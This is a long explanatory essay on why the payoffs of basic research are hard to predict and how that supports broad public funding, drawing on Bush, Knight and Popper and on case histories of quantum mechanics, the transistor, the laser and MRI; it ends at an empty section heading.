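# Why the results of basic research are hard to predict, and the case for public funding of many uncertain projects

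## What basic research is and how the argument for funding it runs

Basic research is the search for new knowledge without a particular application in view. Governments fund much of it, mostly in universities and public laboratories. Taxpayers get no product in exchange for a study of how stars burn or how cells divide, so scientists and officials have had to explain why the state should pay. According to a familiar argument that took shape in the 1940s, nobody can tell in advance which studies will lead to something valuable, a few lead to something enormously valuable, and private firms cannot collect enough of that value to justify doing the work. On this argument, the state should support many different studies and accept that most will produce little of value.

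The parts of this argument need different kinds of evidence, but people seldom examine them separately, perhaps because each sounds close to obvious. A story about a lucky discovery, for instance, is evidence about whether anyone can forecast research, but not about whether a firm would have paid for the same work.

### The standard definitions

Government statisticians take their wording from the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), a guide to measuring research and development (R&D). The OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is an association of mostly rich countries. It divides R&D into three activities:

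- **Basic research** is "experimental or theoretical work undertaken primarily to acquire new knowledge" about what lies beneath the things we observe, with no "particular application or use in view".
- **Applied research** is also original investigation in search of new knowledge, but it mainly serves "a specific, practical aim or objective".
- **Experimental development** is "systematic work" that builds on earlier research and on practical experience, adds to what people know, and aims at new or better products or processes.

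One of the OECD's examples covers all three, using polymers, the long chain molecules that make up plastics and other materials. A chemist who studies a class of polymer-forming reactions under various conditions is doing basic research. The chemist moves to applied research when trying to adjust one of those reactions to give the polymer particular mechanical properties. Experimental development begins when engineers scale up the adjusted process from the laboratory and investigate ways to manufacture the polymer and things to make from it.

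The same people might do all of this in the same building, but the activities differ in the use that the researchers expect. For doubtful cases, the OECD also suggests asking how far off an application is and how wide a range of fields it might serve. The classification doesn't change if somebody later makes money from a basic study, or if nobody can use the result of a drug project.

The OECD calls basic research "oriented" when researchers have no specific use in view but do have a direction, such as saving energy. Pure basic research seeks no economic or social benefit. The OECD also warns that basic research, applied research and development do not necessarily follow in that order. Development work can inform basic research, and basic research can lead straight to a product.

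The OECD counts an activity as R&D only if its outcome, or at least its cost in time and money, is uncertain at the start. This applies to a car maker testing an unfamiliar technology as much as to a physicist, so uncertainty is not unique to basic research. Anyone who defends public funding of basic research because it is unpredictable must therefore mean a stronger kind of uncertainty. The chemist studying polymer reactions may be unable even to list the possible uses of the results, whereas the car maker knows what success would look like and who would buy it.

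### Pasteur and research with two aims

The definitions sort research by purpose, but a researcher can have more than one. Louis Pasteur is the usual example. From 1854 to 1857 he was a professor and dean at Lille, in northern France, where a man who distilled alcohol from sugar beet asked him why some vats of fermenting juice were going bad. Investigating them served both a practical and a scientific purpose. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, Pasteur's superiors had urged him to serve practical ends, and his work on organic molecules had already made him want to know how fermentation changed them.

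Pasteur went on in this way for the rest of his career. Donald Stokes, a political scientist who made him the emblem of such work, lists the practical problems: diseases of silkworms, anthrax in sheep and cattle, cholera in chickens, spoilage in milk, wine and vinegar, rabies in people. While working on them Pasteur also helped to found microbiology. It makes little sense, Stokes argues in *Completing the Bush Model*, to look for him on a line that runs from basic at one end to applied at the other, because he belongs at both ends. Stokes replaces the line with a grid:

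| | No use in view | A use in view |
|---|---|---|
| **Aims at fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research (Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) |
| **Does not aim at it** | Left without a name | Pure applied research (Edison) |

Niels Bohr worked on the structure of the atom with no immediate use in mind. Thomas Edison wanted commercial electric lighting and, by Stokes's account, gave his staff no time to pursue the deeper meaning of what they found. One night Edison heated a filament in a vacuum, saw an odd effect, noted it in his notebook and moved on. Stokes cites the economist Nathan Rosenberg's suggestion that Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had followed it up.

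Pasteur's work at Lille is hard to classify under the OECD's categories. The question about molecules suggests basic research, while the distiller's complaint suggests applied research. The OECD acknowledges that some projects fit more than one category, so it is somewhat unclear what statistics on basic research include.

The example also matters for the funding argument because it separates two claims that are often made together: that nobody can forecast where research will lead, and that researchers do best when they ignore practical problems. Pasteur was working on a practical problem, yet the new science that grew out of such problems went far beyond what a distiller could have asked for. A funder can therefore accept that payoffs are unpredictable and still have no reason, so far, to prefer research like Bohr's to research like Pasteur's.

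### The argument in steps

A project's *payoff* here means the value to society of whatever it leads to, whoever receives that value. A *portfolio* means the set of projects a funder supports, judged as a whole. The argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. *Nobody can forecast the payoffs of individual basic research projects.* This is a claim of fact. One can test it by collecting forecasts and comparing them with what happened.
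2. *A few payoffs are very large, and most are small or nil.* This is also a claim of fact, about how payoffs are distributed.
3. *It is therefore better to fund many different projects than a few favourites.* This is a claim about policy. It depends on the facts above it, on some mathematics, and on what the funder wants: the highest total payoff, say, or a good chance of at least one great success.
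4. *Firms will fund too little of this work.* How much firms spend, and why, is a matter of fact. "Too little" needs a yardstick, and economists normally use the amount that would be best for society as a whole.
5. *The total gain exceeds the cost.* This is a claim of fact, though whoever does the adding up must first decide what a longer life or a better theory of the atom is worth.

The conclusion of the argument is that the state should fund a broad portfolio of basic research. This is a policy recommendation, and it assumes that the state should spend money where society gains more than it pays.

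The case for publicly funding many uncertain projects combines two separate arguments. The first is that payoffs are unpredictable and very unequal, so anyone with a research budget, including a rich philanthropist, has reason to spread it across many projects. The second is that private funding falls short and the gains from research exceed its cost, so the state has reason to fund research. Someone could accept only the first and think private foundations can fund a wide enough spread of projects, or accept only the second and want the state to concentrate on a few national goals.

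The word "total" in the fifth premise also calls for some caution. A research programme can be worth more than it costs and still be too big, if the last projects funded are worth less than they cost. The five premises don't rule this out, so a finance ministry cannot use them to decide whether to raise or cut its current research budget.

The first premise on the list also needs qualifying, because it has to mean that forecasts are poor, not that they are impossible. If nobody could forecast anything about any project, a funder would have no grounds for choosing between a good proposal and a hopeless one. Almost nobody believes that, and funding agencies employ reviewers to make such choices. How widely a funder should spread its money across projects depends on how poor the forecasts are.

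### Where the argument came from

Abraham Flexner, an educator who directed the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, described a conversation with George Eastman in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, an essay for *Harper's* magazine (Flexner, 1939). Eastman wanted to leave his fortune to education in useful subjects, and Flexner asked him to name the most useful worker in science. Eastman chose Guglielmo Marconi, the radio pioneer. Flexner replied that Marconi had contributed only the last technical detail and that the credit belonged to James Clerk Maxwell, who worked out the theory of electromagnetism from 1865, and Heinrich Hertz, who detected the waves in 1887 and 1888. He said that neither man had thought about how the work might be used.

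Flexner admitted that free inquiry would support "some harmless cranks" and that the waste "looks prodigious", but he argued that all the waste in the history of bacteriology was as nothing beside the benefits. This is a rough version of the claim that a few large successes make up for everything else. But he did not try to count the failures, and a list of successes cannot show how often research driven by curiosity succeeds. He was also not quite consistent about scientists' motives. He counts Pasteur among the scientists whose discoveries depended on keeping the idea of use out of their minds, but elsewhere praises him for taking on brewers' problems and drawing far-reaching theory from them.

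People who quote Flexner's essay in support of research budgets tend to leave out its main point, which is that practical use is not what justifies research. He thought a new scientific fact, like a poem or a symphony, needed no further justification. He did not ask for government money in the essay, and a private gift funded his own institute.

The argument for government funding came six years later. Vannevar Bush, an engineer, had run the US government's wartime research office, and in November 1944 President Roosevelt asked him what the government could do for research in peacetime. Bush (1945), in *Science—the Endless Frontier*, restated the point of Flexner's stories as a statistical claim. He wrote that some fraction of basic projects was certain to yield important and useful discoveries, but "the results of any one particular investigation cannot be predicted with accuracy". He added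 that industry would not fill the gap in funding, because basic research is "essentially noncommercial in nature". As evidence, he cited figures showing that between 1930 and 1940 research spending by industry and government, nearly all of it applied, rose from about six times to nearly ten times the spending of universities and research institutes. Bush proposed a federal programme that would start at about $10 million a year and might reach $50 million after five years.

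Bush was right that some useful discoveries are bound to result if the state funds enough projects, but they may not be worth what all the projects cost. Stokes found another weakness in Bush's argument. Bush warned that a nation relying on others for its basic science would fall behind in industry, but he also wrote that American inventors of the nineteenth century had made great advances by building largely on European discoveries. If a country can use foreign research that easily, its government may wonder why its own taxpayers should pay for basic research.

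Congress created the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1950. It was smaller than Bush had wanted because other agencies had by then taken over nuclear, military and medical research. His ideas about basic research lasted much longer than his plan for an agency.

Two economists then gave the argument a theoretical basis. Richard Nelson's "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959) treated basic research as making later inventions possible, across a range that he described in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"* as unpredictable but often large. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow concluded from the economics of information that private enterprise will underinvest in research, and most of all in basic research. He thought it very hard to work out how much a government should spend, and suggested that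 it might have to go by the returns on past research.

### How much the United States spends

The sums have grown a good deal since Bush's $50 million. *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D* (Campbell, Jaeger Nelson and colleagues, July 2026), a working paper for the US Congressional Budget Office, puts federal outlays on R&D at about $179 billion in the 2024 fiscal year. Defense received $89.9 billion and nondefense agencies $88.9 billion. More than half of the nondefense money, $48.7 billion, went through the Department of Health and Human Services, nearly all of it to the National Institutes of Health. NASA spent $11.4 billion, the Department of Energy $10.2 billion outside its nuclear weapons work, and the NSF $6.9 billion, about 4% of the federal total.

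Other totals exist because agencies count money at different stages. Outlays are payments the government has made. Obligations are legal commitments to pay, sometimes over several years. Preliminary figures put obligations for the same fiscal year at $195.7 billion, according to *Federal R&D Obligations for the NIH Decline in FY24* in the trade publication Instrument Business Outlook.

Both figures include applied research and experimental development as well as basic research. The OECD's definition of experimental development covers much of the flight testing done to integrate a new fighter-bomber into an air defence system. On the nondefense side, one of the larger accounts funds NASA's deep space exploration systems. Comparing the gains from basic research with the full $179 billion therefore greatly overstates the cost.

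## What it means to say that research is unpredictable

The argument for public funding starts from the premise that nobody can forecast the payoffs of individual basic research projects. A forecaster could be wrong about at least four things: whether a project will reach its scientific aim, what people will use the result for, when they will use it, and who will gain. The word "unpredictable" doesn't distinguish among these, though a project can be easy to forecast in one respect and impossible in another.

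### Four questions about one project

Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in the 1960s, and it became a central part of the standard model, their theory of elementary particles and the forces between them. In 2012 experimenters at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced that they had found it. In a late-stage drug trial, by contrast, a company gives a drug to a large group of patients with a particular disease and compares them with similar patients who do not get it.

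| | Search for the Higgs boson | Late-stage drug trial |
|---|---|---|
| **Will it reach its scientific aim?** | Physicists had good theoretical reasons to expect so | Uncertain, because the drug may not work |
| **What will people use the result for?** | Nobody knows | Treating that disease |
| **When?** | Nobody knows | Soon after regulators approve the drug |
| **Who will gain?** | Nobody knows, beyond the physicists themselves | Patients with the disease, and the company |

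The Harvard astronomer Abraham Loeb makes the same distinction in the Higgs case. He writes in *How to Nurture Scientific Discoveries Despite Their Unpredictable Nature* (2012) that physicists anticipated the discovery, but that it may lead to advances in directions nobody foresees.

Many drugs fail, but companies have run so many trials that an analyst can estimate a new drug's chances by looking up how often drugs for similar diseases passed. The results of basic research are harder to predict because there is no comparable record of how often a discovery such as a new boson leads to an industry.

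Even the drug company knows less about a drug's uses than the table suggests. Doctors first used beta-blockers for two heart conditions, irregular heartbeat and angina. Nathan Rosenberg reports in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that by the 1990s doctors were prescribing them for more than 20 conditions, including high blood pressure and alcoholism. Aspirin had been on sale for nearly a century before researchers established that it reduces heart attacks.

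The scientific result can also be a surprise. In the early 1960s NASA asked a panel of experts about a proposal for an X-ray telescope in space. The panel expected it to detect little besides stars like the Sun, and the proposal failed. By Loeb's account it took another decade to launch *Uhuru*, the first X-ray astronomy satellite. Astronomers now know that the X-ray sky contains black holes pulling in matter, the remains of exploded stars, and clusters of galaxies. Loeb contrasts this with a billion-dollar effort to learn whether the energy density of empty space has stayed constant to within a percent. That project is bound to produce an answer, and the form of the answer is known in advance.

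Who gains from a discovery may depend little on who made it. In *Radical Innovations*, a later BBVA OpenMind essay, Rosenberg lists radar, the jet engine, penicillin and the CT scanner as inventions that originated in Britain but in which British industry failed to stay competitive. Established companies often miss their chance too. Nelson (1959) remarked on their inability to see how profitable a radically new invention might be. Western Union, the telegraph company, turned down the chance to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent for $100,000.

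### Risk and deep uncertainty

Not knowing whether a drug will work is a different kind of uncertainty from not knowing what a boson is good for. The standard account of the difference comes from the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which describes three situations in which people talk about chances. Anyone can work out the chance of rolling a six with a fair die by reasoning. An insurer estimating the chance of a fire in a building has to count how often similar buildings have burned. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can make an estimate, and even judge how good it is, but the decision is so unlike any other that there are too few similar cases to count.

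Knight called the first two situations *risk* and the last *uncertainty*. In this report, risk means knowing the probabilities but not the outcome, and *deep uncertainty* means not knowing the probabilities, or not even being able to list the possible outcomes.

A calculation shows why the difference matters to a funder. The expected payoff of a project is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value:

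expected payoff = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

If a project has a 1 in 10 chance of producing something worth $50 million and otherwise produces nothing, its expected payoff is $5 million. A funder can calculate this under risk, but under deep uncertainty may not know the probabilities, or even the possible outcomes.

Knight used an urn to illustrate uncertainty. One person knows only that it holds red and black balls, and another knows that there are three red balls for every black one. A funder wondering about the uses of the Higgs boson knows less than either, like someone who has no idea what is in the urn. Townsend and colleagues (2024) argue that this is close to what Knight had in mind. On their reading, his true uncertainty is about what is possible, whereas statistical uncertainty is about what is actually the case.

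Nobody can list all the possible uses of a result in advance, because a use combines the result with other things, and people can only list combinations of things they have thought of. Loeb, in the World Economic Forum's *Should research always have clear objectives?*, notes that Einstein did not foresee the importance of his theory of gravity for GPS. According to the theory, clocks run faster where gravity is weaker, and satellite navigation would drift badly if engineers did not correct for this. To list that use in 1915, a committee would have had to think of navigation satellites and of clocks accurate enough for the effect to matter. The committee could have added an entry for "something else", but it would have had no way to put a value on it.

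Knight did not treat the boundary as sharp. He thought that nothing is absolutely unique, so one can always find a group of similar cases by defining "similar" loosely enough. But it is hard to choose the right group. A funder could compare a proposed particle collider with earlier colliders, with all physics projects, or with all large construction projects. Each comparison gives a different success rate, and the new collider may differ from the old ones in the respect that matters.

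### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that part of this ignorance followed from logic alone. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked the view that scientific laws of history allow us to foretell where society is heading, a view he associated with Marxism. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a commentary on the book, gives the outline of his argument:

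1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the future course of human history.

Few people would dispute the first premise. Someone forecasting the wars of the twentieth century in 1890, for example, would have needed to know about nuclear weapons. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which Popper defended by pointing out that anyone who could say today what scientists will discover tomorrow would have discovered it already, so it would not be tomorrow's discovery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that no scientific predictor, "human or otherwise", can predict its own future results. A cleverer committee or a larger computer would therefore not solve the problem.

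Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true only because of how Popper defines future knowledge. If future knowledge means "what people will know later and do not know now", then by definition nobody knows any of it now, but it doesn't follow that any such knowledge exists. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they cannot know the right answers to questions they don't know the right answers to, which is correct but doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions.

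The objection seems sound, but it barely weakens the case for funding research. *Mises Wire* itself accepts that unexpected knowledge has shaped the past and will probably shape the future, which is all a funder needs. However, the claim then rests on experience instead of logic, and experience may differ between fields.

Popper's argument is also narrower than people sometimes suppose, because it rules out only knowing the full content of an idea before anybody has had it. Physicists in the 1960s had already written down the idea of the Higgs boson but had no evidence that it was true, and the argument allowed them to expect that evidence to turn up. It also allows partial forecasts, such as those of people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to build a set.

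Saying that research is unpredictable also leaves room for forecasts about how often things happen. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who commented on Rosenberg's paper, mentions that 70% of the new products that reach supermarket shelves disappear within 12 months. A shopkeeper can plan around that figure without knowing which products will disappear. Similarly, we can expect astronomers to find more planets around other stars in the next decade without knowing where, and a funder can estimate how many grants in a field will lead to a publishable result.

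### Why uses stay uncertain after an invention works

Rosenberg thought that the eventual uses of a major invention are hard to predict even after somebody has built a device that works. He preferred the word "ignorance" to "uncertainty" for what people know about those uses, because they lack even a slightly informative set of probabilities. He attributes the opposing view to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who he says thought that the first entrepreneur resolves the big uncertainties and makes things easy for imitators.

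The prospects of an invention are hard to judge partly because it arrives in a primitive form. In 1949 Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, rejected the idea that computers had a large market. The first electronic digital computer, the ENIAC, had 18,000 vacuum tubes and was more than 100 feet long. Watson was nearly right about the demand for the ENIAC, but he didn't foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become. Experts on the technology itself can make the same mistake. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called a gas turbine for aircraft impractical, judging that it would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, against slightly more than one pound for existing engines. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

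An invention may also be of little use until somebody makes another one. After dynamos were introduced in the early 1880s, cheaper electricity led almost at once to an electrochemical industry, which made aluminium among other things. Factories took much longer to adopt electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings around them, and many preferred to wait until the old buildings wore out. The share of American factories using electric power rose from only 25% in 1910 to 75% in 1930, and the gains began to appear in productivity figures only in the 1920s, some 40 years after the dynamo. An investor who correctly predicted the electric factory in 1885 could still have lost a fortune by investing too early.

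People also judge a new device by the job the old one did. In the 1830s and 1840s they thought of railways as feeders for the canals. Bell's telephone patent was titled "Improvements in Telegraphy". Marconi expected radio to carry private messages where wires could not reach, for shipping lines, newspapers and navies. When somebody proposed broadcasting to the public, a future leader of the industry could think of no regular use for it except Sunday sermons. The idea of music and news in every household came from David Sarnoff, an immigrant with little education who later led the radio company RCA.

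The inventors of the steam engine wanted to pump water out of mines, and for a long time people regarded it purely as a pump. Later engineers improved it enough to drive textile mills, then trains and ships, and eventually electric generators. The inventors could hardly have foreseen the improvements and investments that each of these uses depended on.

Rosenberg admits that his evidence is anecdotal and that he deliberately picked important innovations, so his evidence has the same weakness as Flexner's list of successes. Mokyr remarks that it is fun to collect failed predictions about technology, but much less fun to collect the gadgets that people rightly expected to come to nothing. The stories are still good evidence that people often greatly underestimate inventions that turn out to matter.

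These examples also suggest that unpredictability does not set basic research apart. Rosenberg argues that product design and development involve the same uncertainty. Marconi, for instance, had a working radio and still misjudged its uses. If not knowing how work will be used were enough to justify public money, it would also justify public money for much industrial development.

### Predicting one project and predicting the total

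Defenders of public funding, Bush among them, say that the results of single projects are unpredictable. But their case also requires the total value of many projects to be fairly predictable, or at least likely to exceed the cost. Otherwise, a finance minister could object that nobody knows whether research will be worth the money.

Individual outcomes can be unpredictable even when their total is predictable, and the insurance business depends on this. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses, each with a 1 in 200 chance of burning down in a given year. Nobody can say whether a particular house will burn, but the insurer can expect about 50 fires. If fires are independent, the standard deviation (the usual measure of how far the number strays from its average) is √(*np*(1 − *p*)) for *n* houses that each burn with probability *p*. Here that comes to about 7, so in roughly 19 years out of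 20 the insurer will see between 36 and 64 fires. With a million houses, the expected number is 5,000 and the standard deviation is about 71, or 1.4% of the expected number, compared with 14% for 10,000 houses.

This works only if the fires are independent. As Knight observed, a fire tends to spread, so losses come in groups. Suppose the 10,000 houses stand in 100 wooden blocks of 100, a fire anywhere in a block destroys the whole block, and each house's chance of burning is still 1 in 200. The insurer still loses 50 houses a year on average, but in about six years out of ten it loses none, and in the others it loses at least 100. The standard deviation rises from about 7 houses to about 71.

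Research projects can also fail or succeed together. If ten projects rest on the same mistaken theory, funding all ten gives little protection against failure. Many uses of the computer were impractical while it ran on vacuum tubes and became practical once engineers switched to transistors. Mokyr goes further and says that society cannot diversify away the uncertainty of technological change, although individual firms can. He is thinking of questions such as whether nuclear power or fossil fuels will prevail, where the outcome is the same for everyone. He is right that funding more projects cannot remove this kind of uncertainty, but a funder can expect exploring several technologies to be worth the cost without knowing which will win.

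The insurer also knows the most it can lose on a house. The possible value of a discovery has no such limit, so a single project can change the total value of a whole generation of research.

Deep uncertainty raises a further difficulty, because the insurer started with a figure of 1 in 200 and the research funder has nothing comparable. This difficulty is serious but not decisive. An insurer can count burnt houses without listing the causes of fire, and an economist can in principle add up the gains from past research even if nobody could have listed its uses beforehand. Knight even found some regularity among cases that looked unique. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London would insure against the postponement of a coronation, or against bad weather in places with no weather records, and the premiums covered the losses if the estimates were careful. But he warned that such regularity appears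 only after the fact, and that a working life is too short to make much use of it in prediction.

A funder who relies on past results has to assume that future research will resemble past research. Popper distinguished trends from laws. He accepted that trends exist and are useful to observe, but a trend, unlike a law, can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. High returns from public research over some period are a trend in this sense, and they might not continue if, say, scientists had already made the easier discoveries.

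Even the total benefit of past research is hard to measure. Rosenberg points out in his later essay that the cost of a telescope is easy to find out, while the benefits of basic research are close to unmeasurable. Long delays add to the difficulty. An insurer learns within a year whether its premiums are too low, but someone who paid for research on electricity in the early 1880s would have waited until the 1920s to see much of the return from factories, and by then would have been choosing among quite different projects.

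## Quantum mechanics and other cases of unforeseen use

People who argue that basic research has uses nobody can predict usually mention quantum mechanics, the theory of how matter and light behave at the scale of atoms. Texas A&M (2026) lists lasers, quantum cryptography and better medical imaging among the ways it affects daily life. Ball, in *The quantum leap*, writes that no one could have imagined how people would use the discovery. That is roughly true of the theorists of the 1920s, but much less true of the people who turned the theory into devices, who often knew what they wanted.

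### From lamp standards to a theory of atoms

In the 1890s, German gas and electric companies were competing to light streets and houses, but they had no reliable standard for the brightness of a lamp. The Imperial Institute of Physics and Technology, a government laboratory in Berlin, tried to base one on the light escaping through a small hole in a heated cavity, because the spectrum of that light depends only on the cavity's temperature. The institute's physicists measured how much energy came out at each wavelength, and by 1900 their infrared measurements did not match the best formula available.

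Max Planck, a theorist at the University of Berlin, found a formula that fitted the measurements. To derive it, he had to assume that matter gives off and absorbs energy only in packets of size *E* = *hf*, where *f* is the frequency of the light and *h* is a very small constant. Tegmark and Wheeler, in *100 Years of the Quantum*, call his announcement on 14 December 1900 the first shot of the quantum revolution, and add that Planck was reluctant to accept the assumption for many years. The German state paid for the measurements and for Planck's salary, but an official defending the measurements at the time could have promised little more than better standards for lamps.

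The full theory took another quarter of a century. According to the physics of 1911, the electron in a hydrogen atom should have spiralled into the nucleus in about a trillionth of a second. Niels Bohr avoided this problem in 1913 by allowing the electron only certain orbits, but he couldn't explain why it kept to them. In 1923 Louis de Broglie suggested in a doctoral thesis that electrons behave like waves, an idea so new that the examiners sought outside advice before accepting the thesis. Werner Heisenberg, Max Born and Pascual Jordan worked out a complete theory in 1925, and Erwin Schrödinger reached an equivalent one by a different route within months.

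State universities paid most of these men, but charities also funded some of the work. The Carlsberg Foundation, endowed by a Danish brewer, supported Bohr. The International Education Board, which John D. Rockefeller Jr. financed, helped enlarge Bohr's institute in Copenhagen and paid for Heisenberg to work there in 1924 and 1925. The case therefore fits the claim that firms had little reason to pay for such work, but it does not show that only a government would.

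The theorists wanted to explain the light that atoms give off and the pattern of the periodic table. Paul Dirac, another founder of the theory, wrote in 1929 that physicists now had the laws behind a large part of physics and the whole of chemistry. Anyone could see that a theory of chemistry might be useful, but nobody at the time could have named the devices that would come from it.

### The transistor

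Felix Bloch, a student of Heisenberg's, applied quantum mechanics to crystals in 1928, and in 1931 Alan Wilson used it to explain why some solids conduct electricity and others do not. An electron in a single atom can have only certain energies. When atoms pack together in a crystal, each of these energies spreads into a band of closely spaced ones, with gaps between the bands. Electrons in a completely full band cannot carry a current. In an insulator, the gap above the full band is too wide for electrons to cross. In a semiconductor such as silicon, the gap is narrow enough for a few to cross. A trace of the right impurity can multiply the number of electrons free to move, so engineers can control how the material conducts by controlling its impurities.

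By the time this theory reached Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, managers there had a use in mind. Mervin Kelly, the director of research from 1936, wanted electronic switches to replace the slow mechanical relays in telephone exchanges. During the Second World War, the US government paid for work on purer silicon and germanium for the crystal detectors in radar receivers. In 1945 Kelly set up a group to study solids, co-led by William Shockley, which hoped among other things to make a solid-state amplifier. Shockley's first design failed. John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were shielding the inside of the crystal, and in December 1947 he and Walter Brattain amplified a signal by pressing two closely spaced gold contacts onto a piece of germanium.

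The transistor came out of a directed industrial programme, and people foresaw its use in telephone exchanges before it existed, but nobody at Bell Labs was planning for the pocket computer. European universities and charities funded the theory, the American military funded the pure materials, and telephone subscribers funded the device itself. A firm, AT&T, paid for the decisive last stage, although it was unusual in being a near monopoly.

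### The laser

The principle of the laser, stimulated emission, goes back to Einstein, as Science Norway's *Quantum mechanics is 100 years old* mentions. An atom that has absorbed energy can drop to a lower state and give off light. In a paper of 1917 Einstein reasoned that passing light of the right frequency makes the atom do so sooner, and that the new light travels in the same direction as the old. A weak beam will therefore grow as it passes through a material, provided that more atoms are in the higher state than in the lower one. Ordinarily the reverse is true. If *N*₁ atoms are in the lower state and *N*₂ in the higher, then at temperature *T*

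*N*₂/*N*₁ = e^(−*hf*/*kT*)

where *k* is a constant. For red light at room temperature the ratio is about 10⁻³⁰, so practically every atom absorbs light and none amplifies it. In 1917 Einstein was trying to derive Planck's formula in a new way, and a funder could hardly have seen an industry in the result.

Charles Townes of Columbia University thought of a way round the problem in 1951. He wanted a source of very short microwaves for studying molecules, while the armed services, which funded his laboratory, were interested in radar and communications. Roe writes in *We Need Undirected Research* that Bohr and Isidor Rabi, a Nobel laureate in the field who chaired Townes's department, both told Townes he was wasting his time. A few months before the first success, Rabi and another colleague urged him to stop because they thought the work was a waste of money. Roe dates the group's first working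 *maser*, which amplifies microwaves, to 1953. Townes and Arthur Schawlow published a theory of how to do the same with light in 1958, and Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960 at the laboratories of Hughes, an aircraft company.

At each stage after 1951, the researchers knew what they wanted to build but had a poor idea of how people would use it. Rosenberg reports that Bell Labs' patent lawyers at first saw no reason to patent the laser, because they thought it had nothing to do with telephones. Lasers now send most long-distance telephone traffic down glass fibres.

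### Magnetic resonance imaging

Magnetic resonance imaging, or MRI, makes pictures of the inside of the body without X-rays. It relies on the fact that the nucleus of a hydrogen atom acts like a small magnet. In a magnetic field of strength *B* the nucleus can have only two energies, and radio waves move it from one to the other if their frequency is

*f* = 42.6 MHz × *B*, with *B* in teslas.

Rabi first observed this kind of resonance in 1938, in a beam of molecules. His colleague Harold Urey had given him half of a charitable grant from the Carnegie Institution, which paid for part of the work. Felix Bloch, by then at Stanford, and Edward Purcell at Harvard detected the resonance in ordinary liquids and solids in the winter of 1945–46. Purcell and two colleagues worked in their spare time with a borrowed magnet. All of them wanted to measure the magnetism of nuclei. Chemists soon found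 that a nucleus's resonant frequency depends slightly on the atoms nearby, which made the method useful for identifying molecules, and firms were selling instruments by the 1950s.

In the early 1970s Paul Lauterbur, a chemist at the State University of New York at Stony Brook, saw how to make pictures using nuclear magnetic resonance. If the magnetic field is slightly stronger on one side of the body than on the other, nuclei in different places respond to different frequencies. If the field rises by 0.01 teslas per metre, it differs by 0.0001 teslas between two points one centimetre apart. Their frequencies then differ by about 4,300 cycles per second, which a radio receiver can easily separate. Lauterbur published an image of two tubes of water in 1973, after *Nature* had first rejected the paper. By then the medical use was no longer hard to imagine, because Raymond Damadian had reported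 in 1971 that tumours and healthy tissue from rats gave different signals.

Hospitals also needed a strong, steady magnet big enough to hold a person. This came from separate research at Bell Labs on superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance but that usually lose this property in a strong magnetic field. John Kunzler found one that kept it. Roe, who heard Kunzler tell the story, recalls that a sceptical boss promised a bottle of Scotch for every kilogauss above five that the material withstood, and backed out at about 72. (Ten kilogauss make one tesla.)

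MRI depended on quantum mechanics, wartime radio engineering, superconductors and computers. Hospitals would not have MRI if any one of these were missing, but crediting each field with the full value of MRI would count that value several times.

### Does 30% of the economy rest on quantum mechanics?

Tegmark and Wheeler wrote at the centenary of quantum theory that about 30% of US gross national product was "based on inventions made possible by quantum mechanics". They attributed the figure to "a recent estimate" that they did not identify. *Quantum GDP* (2014), a blog post, quotes Norm Augustine, a former head of the aerospace company Lockheed, as saying that people put the figure at a third, but "only half jokingly". The blogger had often seen the number but never a detailed analysis of it.

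The number probably comes from a somewhat detailed analysis by Lederman and Carrigan (1987), both physicists at Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory. In *What Fraction of the U.S. GNP Makes Use of Devices Invented*, they estimated that 23% of U.S. GNP in 1983 relied on quantum theory, and remarked that it made little difference whether the true number was 20% or 30%. They warned readers to use the result "only for occasional discussions" and otherwise to consult "your personal economist".

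They went through the national accounts sector by sector and guessed a share for each: 75% of electrical and electronic manufacturing, 75% of communications, 50% of chemicals, 50% of utilities, 10% of trucking. This gave $235.9 billion out of $1,005.2 billion, or 23%. They assumed that the same 23% applied to trade, finance, services and government, which together came to $1,646 billion, or about 62% of the income in their table. The $235.9 billion they estimated directly is roughly 9% of the table's total income.

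The guesses are also generous, since half of the petroleum industry's income is a lot to credit to the study of atoms. The larger problem is that Lederman and Carrigan estimated the share of economic activity that uses quantum devices, whereas a funder would want to know how much smaller the economy would be without them. A trucking firm that tracks its lorries by computer would still carry goods if it had to use paper. The same method would give very high figures for electricity, steel and writing, and the total would soon pass 100%. Lederman and Carrigan partly conceded this when they pointed out that economic activity would fall to zero if every solid-state device stopped working at once, and that nobody should credit quantum theory with 100%.

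The figure also isn't a rate of return. Lederman and Carrigan compared about $280 billion a year in federal taxes from quantum-based activity with the $10 billion a year that the federal government then spent on basic research. But the work they credited was done between 1900 and 1930, mostly in Europe, and American taxpayers paid for very little of it.

The American Physical Society made a narrower estimate that industrial physics contributed $2.3 trillion in 2016, or 12.6% of US output, according to *New report on industrial physics and its role in the US economy* (2019). This figure covers all physics, including much that is older than quantum theory, and it too counts activity that uses physics. Quantum mechanics has clearly been worth far more than it cost, but nobody has shown that it is worth 30% of the economy.

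### Number theory, neural networks and algae

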